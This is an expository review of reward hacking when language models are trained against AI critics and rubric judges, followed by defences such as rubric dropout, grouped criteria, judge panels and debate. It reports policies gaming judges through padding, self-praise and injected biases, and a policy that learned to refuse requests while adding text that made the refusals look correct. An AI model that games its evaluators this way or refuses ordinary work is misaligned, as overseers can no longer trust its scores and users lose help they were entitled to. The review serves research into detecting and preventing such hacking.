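Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a calibrated critic could replace an answer key in training. The critic belongs to their company, FuturixAI, which had an interest in a good result. It is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a new output layer that assigns probabilities to a list of options. For each solution to a mathematics problem, it estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the answer key.

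The researchers averaged the probability over both orders of the options and applied the Platt conversion shown above for the company's critic. They promote the method as needing about a hundred labels, but fitted this conversion on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. The two fitted numbers did not change during training.

The policy was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained for 100 steps using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Other runs differed only in the reward. One used the answer key, to show how well a perfect pass/fail reward does. Another used random rewards, which can sometimes improve Qwen models. A third used an ordinary judge built from the same 27-billion-parameter model and calibrated on the same labels. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and the share of problems that the policy solved at least once in four attempts.

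| Reward | Accuracy | Solved in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 85.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | 85.8% |
| Ordinary judge, calibrated | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| Company's critic, calibrated | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 89.2% |

Training with the company's critic raised accuracy from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as training with the answer key (the 95% interval for the difference was −1.75 to +1.5 points). Training with random rewards added only 0.65 points, which could be chance, so the improvement came from the information in the critic's scores.

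The company's critic stayed fairly well calibrated as the policy changed. Over the 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training, the critic's expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. Its average score remained 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. When only one answer in a group of eight was correct, the critic gave it the highest score 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge.

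The better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. The policy trained with the company's critic finished 1.3 points more accurate than the one trained with the ordinary judge, with an interval from −0.5 to +3.1. One reason is that in 57% of groups the eight answers were all correct or all incorrect, which left little to learn from better scores. The experiment also had no run with the same critic's uncalibrated scores, so we can't tell how much the calibration contributed. The critic was much larger than the policy and may have been good at ranking its answers even without calibration. Each reward had only one training run, and all the training was on mathematics.

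The conversion fitted on mathematics also lowered the critic's expected calibration error (ECE) in four other subjects, but the error on programming tasks was still 0.142. Refitting the conversion on 100 labelled programs reduced that error to 0.090.

### Partial credit and the failure on hard problems

The same critic can give credit for a partly correct solution. It reads the solution in numbered steps and gives a probability for each step being the first with an error, as well as a probability that there is no error. For a solution with *n* steps, its progress score is

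$$\text{progress} = P(\text{no error}) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} P(\text{first error at step } k)\,\frac{k-1}{n}$$

Suppose a solution has five steps, and the critic gives a 10% chance that there is no error, a 30% chance that the first error is in step 2 and a 60% chance that it is in step 4. The progress score is the expected fraction of steps completed before the first error, which is 0.10 + 0.30 × 1/5 + 0.60 × 3/5 = 0.52. If *r* is the calibrated probability that the final answer is correct, the full reward is *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.5 × progress. With *r* at 0.2, this solution earns 0.41. Eight failed solutions can receive eight different scores this way, whereas grading against an answer key would give them all zero.

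To check whether the critic found real errors, Agnihotri and Kapoor had the policy restart 800 failed solutions. It reached the correct answer 13.3% of the time when it restarted just before the step the critic had flagged, but only 6.9% when it restarted just after. With randomly chosen steps, the success rates before and after were about the same.

The researchers then trained new policies for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. Partial credit should help most on these problems.

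| Reward on hard problems | MATH-500 | Hardest MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 44.8% |
| Critic only, with partial credit | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Answer key | 75.3% | 50.6% |
| Answer key, with partial credit from the critic | 75.7% | 52.1% |

The critic alone now fell 1.2 points short of the answer key, though with one run each the gap could be chance. Its probabilities had become overconfident, averaging 0.28 when the true accuracy was 0.17. It gave only 65% of the correct answers a probability above 0.5. The average reward, including partial credit, was 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0. Some of that narrowing was deliberate, since failed solutions had an average progress score of 0.51 and would get about 0.26 from partial credit alone.

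A drop in the share of correct answers probably explains much of the overconfidence. In the labelled set used to fit the conversion, 36% of answers were correct. If that share falls to 17% and the critic still scores correct and incorrect answers as before, a stated probability of 0.50 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.27. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the conversion on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but they have not yet trained a policy that way.

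## How generators exploit a critic

Every critic overrates some texts and underrates others, and choosing the highest-scoring text favours the overrated ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

Suppose a critic ranks answers correctly except for the 5% that it scores highest, which are bad. Best-of-N picks a bad answer whenever at least one of its drafts falls in that 5%. This happens 19% of the time with 4 drafts, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. The critic is equally accurate in each case, but a larger set of drafts is more likely to include an answer that the critic overrates.

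Random errors have a milder effect. Suppose the quality of a generator's answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the critic adds a random error with the same mean and spread. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that answers with a score of *s* then have an average quality of

$$s \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}} = \frac{s}{2}$$

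The best of 16 drafts has an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25, compared with 4.58 and 2.29 for the best of 1,000. Picking from more drafts widens the gap between score and quality, but it also finds better answers. With errors of this kind, quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. Quality would fall only if the errors followed a different pattern, such as growing larger among the highest-scoring answers.

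### Which errors training can raise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The bias depends on features of the text, such as its length or a confident tone, while the noise varies from one judgement to the next. Best-of-N can pick an answer because of either, since noise only has to raise the answer's score once. Training can raise the average quality and the average bias, because both depend on the text, which the policy controls, but not the average noise, because a phrase that got a lucky score once is no more likely to get one again.

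A scalar reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so all its errors are repeatable, and the policy can learn to exploit those that follow a pattern across many texts.

A bias also has to differ between texts for a policy to exploit it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a critic still ranks texts correctly if it overrates them all by the same amount. The damage comes from features that raise the score without raising quality. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers end with a sentence praising the answer, and this sentence adds 0.2 to the score but nothing to the quality. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy reweights answers by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, so the share ending with this sentence rises to 13% when β is 0.1 and to 53% when β is 0.05.

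Exploitation doesn't require changing the generator's weights. Wahi describes an automatic search for better prompts in which one revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used vocabulary the judge favored, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how real quality changes as a policy optimises a critic's score. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the true reward.

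The score from the smaller model kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model, and let the starting model's true reward be zero. The true reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the true reward is *a*²/(4*b*). Halving *b* doubles both the distance to the peak and the reward there. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

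The KL divergence of best-of-*N* is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so the curve can be written in terms of the number of drafts, *N*. The table uses invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25.

| *d* | KL divergence | Drafts | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |

In this example, the highest-scoring of 22,000 drafts would be no better than the highest-scoring of six. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

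They attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike those in the reward model's training data, and associate this effect with the *b* term. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model learns to favour length and keeps doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models had smaller values of *b*. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

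A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion, and both reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N did for a similar improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, though this result may depend on the experiment's settings.

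### What later studies confirmed and changed

Performance can also rise and then fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this pattern in DPO and similar methods. The reinforcement learning formula fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Win rates still declined after correcting for answer length. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found a rise and fall as standard best-of-N used more drafts.

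Optimising against an imperfect critic doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised imperfect rewards in thousands of small simulated environments and saw this pattern in 19.3% of the experiments. Khalaf and colleagues show that with best-of-N, true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They conclude that the curve never turns more than once, which is correct if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the critic's score increases, but a more irregular critic could produce more turns.

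The size of a critic's largest errors also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. They prove that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The policy can do this by occasionally writing a text that the critic enormously overrates, which barely changes its overall behaviour. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the result is more a warning about future critics than an explanation of current failures.

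Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a critic learns from *M* comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of *K* from the starting model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks exploiting the critic's errors. The logarithm also means that extra data helps only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the square root of log *M* by a factor of only 1.4.

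Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. For their smallest critic, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, compared with 99.0% for growth with log *M* and 80.3% for growth with the square root of *M*. The experiment therefore strongly supports slow growth, but not this exact formula. The tests covered best-of-N and a reweighting of existing answers, not actual reinforcement learning.

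### Credit that stronger judges reject

A rubric gives the critic specific questions to answer, but a policy can still exploit the critic's wrong verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the usual weighted sum of pass/fail verdicts. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and others the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but did not influence training.

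Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of these three judges on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% in both subjects.

The researchers compared the verdicts every 25 training steps. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training verifier passes it now but did not pass it at the previous check. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

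If the policy gains credit for criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and only the first is rejected by all three judges, the rate is 5/10, or 50%. This measure is conservative because all three judges must reject a criterion for it to count.

| Training verifier | Subject | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | rose from 63% to 75% |
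| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the three judges' reward rose much less and then levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, where their exploitation rates rose by about 25 percentage points from near 39%.

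The rate can rise even when the policy isn't gaining more false credit. Suppose the verifier wrongly gives new credit for 100 equally weighted criteria between consecutive checks. If genuine new credits fall from 150 to 50 because the policy has already made the easy improvements, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. HealthBench scores are clearer evidence of harm. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

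Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of false credit into three kinds. These examples apply them to the bicarbonate question:

- In 36.0% of cases, the verifier accepted part of a requirement as the whole. A criterion might ask for an initial dose of 150 mEq and a reason for it, and the verifier passes an answer that gives only the dose.
- In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied. The answer says to give the drug slowly, and the verifier passes a criterion that requires it to state the danger of rapid correction.
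- In 29.4%, it accepted a loose match. The answer discusses bicarbonate treatment in general, and the verifier passes a criterion that requires the correct formula.

The weak verifier gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the two made nearly the same mix of errors. This mix also changed little during training, which suggests that the policy learned to trigger the same errors more often instead of finding new ones. Language models described and sorted the errors, so the exact share of each type is less certain than the overall pattern.

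### A warning from the generator's own probabilities

Running three strong judges throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt. The policy first writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable it finds each of those answers with and without the rubric:

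$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \big[\log p(\text{answer}\mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer}\mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

The logarithms are averages per token, so long answers don't dominate. If an answer's average is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, its contribution is −0.3. A value near zero means the policy has learned to write about the same way without the rubric as with it. In medicine, showing the rubric to the untrained model raised the three judges' reward from 0.25 to 0.75. Training with the weak verifier never raised the reward without the rubric above 0.38.

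The gap closely tracked the three judges' reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Part of this agreement may reflect that both measures rose during training, so the timing of their peaks is a better test. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the judges' peak. With the weak verifiers, the training reward kept rising until the end or almost the end, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

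Stopping at the right moment brought only a small benefit on this measure. In medical runs with the weak verifier, the checkpoint with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13% below the judges' best reward, while the one with the highest training reward scored 0.45% to 1.81% below it. The gap's usefulness as a stopping signal also depends on the rubric. With the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the answers were getting worse in ways the rubric did not cover.

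### When the rubric leaves things out

To separate faults in the rubric from faults in the verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the final medical model trained with the strong verifier. The same three strong judges chose between the two models' answers, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The detailed counts, which exclude ties and cover 432 of the 500 prompts, put these figures at 86.3% and 82.2%. Because strong judges applied the rubric in this test, weaknesses in the training verifier can't explain why the two sets of preferences conflict.

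Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges' instructions were to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. A judge with different instructions might have preferred the trained model more often.

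The researchers suggest that the rubrics rewarded the policy for adding material and rarely penalised it for adding too much. Criteria that check whether something is present, such as a fact or a safety warning, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that check for the absence of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

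The evidence that the balance of criteria caused the longer answers and extra errors is only correlational. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt over the course of training, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The number of presence criteria met had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect, so longer answers may have contained more mistakes just because they made more claims. Testing the cause would require training another policy with more weight on absence criteria, which this study did not do.

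A stronger verifier reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. On HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers grew less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Each setting had a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Adding a known bias to a judge

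In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody can observe true quality directly. Wang and colleagues therefore added a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on the total and used the first judge's score as the clean reward.

The experiments tested four features on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction-following and HealthBench for medicine, for a total of eight runs. The features were certain words, phrases that wish the reader well, praise of the answer itself, and a particular format. Reward hacking appeared in six runs. The policy did not learn to exploit well-wishing phrases on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench, perhaps because these were too rare in its ordinary answers.

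Wang and colleagues defined the start of hacking as the step when the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds. They compared this step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If half the successful answers and a third of the unsuccessful ones had the feature, the ratio would be 2.

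| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | well-wishing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature was more common in successful answers. A likely reason is that training on real quality also makes such a feature more common, giving the policy more chances to find the bonus. Six runs are too few to settle this, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

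How quickly hacking spread seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the words, phrases and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. Format hacking spread much more slowly than the others.

The bonuses harmed performance on related benchmarks. Training on VerInstruct without a bonus raised the score on IFBench, an instruction-following test, from 31.7 to 33.3, but the runs with reward hacking ended between 23.7 and 27.3. In medicine, training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policies trained with the bonuses for words and for well-wishing phrases exploited the critic but still improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2, while the score with the self-praise bonus fell to 36.1.

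The bonus was large, about equal to the clean score of 0.5 that an answer had to exceed to count as successful. Hidden biases in real judges may be smaller and take longer to exploit.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training records for the start of hacking without access to the clean score. In the six runs with hacking, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where its estimate was 82 steps late.

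### When a reasoning judge fails

In their study of judges trained to imitate a larger model, Liu and colleagues found that every judge that graded without reasoning, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to reward hacking. The larger model's grades peaked and then fell in every run. With bigger judges, the peak was higher and the decline came later. A KL penalty did not prevent the decline. Rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the larger model by about two points, but the policy trained against that judge was still reward hacking by the end of training.

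Judges that reasoned before grading appeared to solve the problem, because the larger model's grades for the policies trained with them rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. When the researchers read more than 100 answers from the best-scoring policy, they found that it had learned to refuse requests and add text that made the refusals look correct. The larger model gave these useless answers high grades, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn against the trick.

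The answers also fooled a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers reached 90.8% with similar tricks. A second judge can therefore miss reward hacking if it shares the first one's weaknesses, which is also a risk for the panel of three models used by Mahmoud and colleagues.

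Training the reasoning judges to imitate the larger model's written reasoning as well as its grades probably made them more likely to share its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the grades alone, the larger model's grades for the resulting policies fell, as they did with judges that did not reason. Longer reasoning led to higher grades from the larger model, but it is impossible to tell from these results how much of the gain was real improvement and how much was more effective deception.

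Gao and colleagues did not expect the models in their 2022 experiments to be able to manipulate a reward model, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. The policy that fooled GPT-4.1 had 8 billion parameters, only slightly more than the largest policy they tested.

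## Defences against exploitation and what they achieve

Developers can defend against reward hacking by changing the rubric, the critic or the training procedure. Most defences tested so far only delay or reduce the damage.

### Hiding some criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same targets at every step. If many rubrics ask for a well-organised answer, the policy can open every reply with a bulleted summary and earn those points regardless of the question. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such shortcuts less reliable by removing a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step, while keeping at least three. All answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

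Removing criteria does not change which answers earn higher rewards on average, but it makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion. For example, two answers might each lead their group by five points, one because of a single criterion worth 5 and the other because of five criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first answer's lead is 5 or 0, while the second's is usually 2 or 3. Training should therefore progress more steadily towards answers that are better on many criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a proven mechanism.

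An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the Qwen model's answers to separate benchmark questions, but it never supplied the reward. The table shows Sonnet's scores.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
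|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Hiding criteria barely changed the best scores but slowed the later decline. In science, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. The advantage lasted through two full passes over the data, though each condition had only one run. Smaller models gained between 0 and 5.3 points. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than hiding none.

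With half the criteria hidden, the training judge still gave a lot of false credit, passing 37.2% of medical criteria and 29.5% of scientific ones that the stronger judge rejected. One weakness is that criteria can overlap. If two criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout hides similar criteria together, and it beat ordinary dropout in both subjects at every model size.

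### Making related criteria count together

Dropout leaves the weighted sum in place, so easy criteria can still make up for a missed vital one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes ProRubric, which groups a checklist's criteria by the stages of working out an answer. For a medical question, these stages might be ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go next. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

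On the bicarbonate question, draft A recommended a dangerous dose but earned 11 of 23 points for its formula, calculation steps and use of the patient's data. If the formula were grouped with the safe dose and the reason for it, draft A would lose the formula's five points, and its score would fall from 0.48 to 0.26. Grouping the formula with the calculation steps and the patient's data instead would leave the score at 0.48, so the protection depends on which criteria are grouped together.

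The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical prompts and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text. A language model scored the answers against both sets of criteria.

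| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating from the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum cut appropriateness by more than half while coverage rose. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points but stayed well below the untrained model. Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone does not explain the loss. One overall rating did as well as ProRubric, so the medical results support replacing the sum of separate verdicts more than they support ProRubric in particular. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points and the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2. Imitating good answers without reinforcement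 learning reached 66.3 for appropriateness in medicine but lowered accuracy on other medical and scientific tests.

Points still add up across groups, which is the remaining weakness. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Two judges that saw no rubric disagreed about whether these answers were better than the untrained model's.

A developer can look for this kind of weakness before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Under ProRubric, the first edit raised the reward by 2.2 points and the second lowered it by 2.2. Adding a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points under the weighted sum but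 lowered it by 5.8 under ProRubric.

### Adding criteria as tricks appear

When developers know a trick, they can write a criterion against it. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a policy learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd material such as self-evaluation and one against answers that stop mid-sentence. They report that the tricks disappeared and came back in runs without the criteria, but they give only examples, not rates. They also trained the verifier on experts' verdicts, which raised its F1 score for agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. The trained verifier seemed harder to exploit, but they give no figures for this.

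A fixed list covers only the tricks that somebody has noticed. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) have a language model write new criteria at every training step. For each prompt, the model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version and turns differences that the rubric misses into weighted criteria. About eight criteria remain after it removes duplicates. Some target padding directly, for example by asking that an answer not list too many things.

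The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Rubric | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written criteria | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Human-written, plus new criteria at each step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Before adjusting for length, the new criteria raised the win rate by 8.6 points over the human-written ones. After the adjustment, they did no better than the fixed general criteria and only 2.2 points better than no training, so much of the apparent gain may come from longer answers. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Rezaei and colleagues did not track scores from both the training judge and a stronger judge over time, so their results are clearer evidence of a better policy than of less reward hacking.

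*DR Tulu* applies the same idea to research reports, updating the scoring criteria during training. Each prompt starts with permanent criteria that a language model writes from web search results. During training, the model adds positive criteria for newly found strengths and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying retrieved passages word for word to make citations look accurate. The system drops any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. This improved average benchmark results by up to two points over the permanent criteria alone, but a higher training reward still did not reliably mean a better report.

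Choosing criteria by how much their scores vary carries a risk. When Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives extra weight to high-variance criteria, the stronger judge's late medical score was 27.0%, below the 28.2% for the ordinary rubric. They suggest that scores vary most on the criteria that the policy is just learning to exploit. *DR Tulu*'s negative criteria may offset this, but no experiment has separated their effect from that of choosing criteria by variance.

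### Nine judges, about two votes

A developer might instead replace one judge with a panel, hoping that different models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far the mistakes of nine models from seven companies differed. In most of the tests, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

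If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or 2.18. More judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Independent votes |
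|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 2.0 |

A developer without labelled examples cannot tell which single judge is best, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice. But using judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. The two most similar judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies, and asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike. Giving better judges more weight, or using other established ways to combine votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Ten people's votes were equivalent to roughly four to six independent votes on the sentence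 and explanation tasks.

This weakens panels as a reference standard. Mahmoud and colleagues used three strong judges to measure how much false credit a policy had gained. At a correlation of 0.391, three judges amount to about 1.7 independent ones, though the correlation on medical rubrics may differ. They counted credit as false only if all three judges rejected the criterion, which protects against one overly strict judge. But this rule misses false credit that any one of the three also gives, so if a policy exploited a weakness common to all of them, the panel would not detect the false credit it gained that way.

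Agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Anyone who relies on a panel should therefore have people label a sample of its verdicts, including unanimous ones. In Kohli's tests, about 200 items were enough for a stable estimate of how many independent votes the panel was worth. When a panel supplies the reward, it can average out one judge's quirks, but the policy can still learn to exploit errors the judges share.

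### Training against an opposing critic

In debate training, a critic argues that the answer is wrong before the judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether this protects a weak judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress and to train one comparison model.

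The generator writes a solution, the critic writes a short critique of it, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favour the generator, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model plays both generator and critic, and learns from both roles. The critic's purpose is to look for faults as aggressively as possible. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that it does not need to be honest, because only the generator's first answer is kept after training.

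| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with an opposing critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The larger difference came later in training, when accuracy with the judge alone fell from its peak while the reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts continued to track the correct answers.

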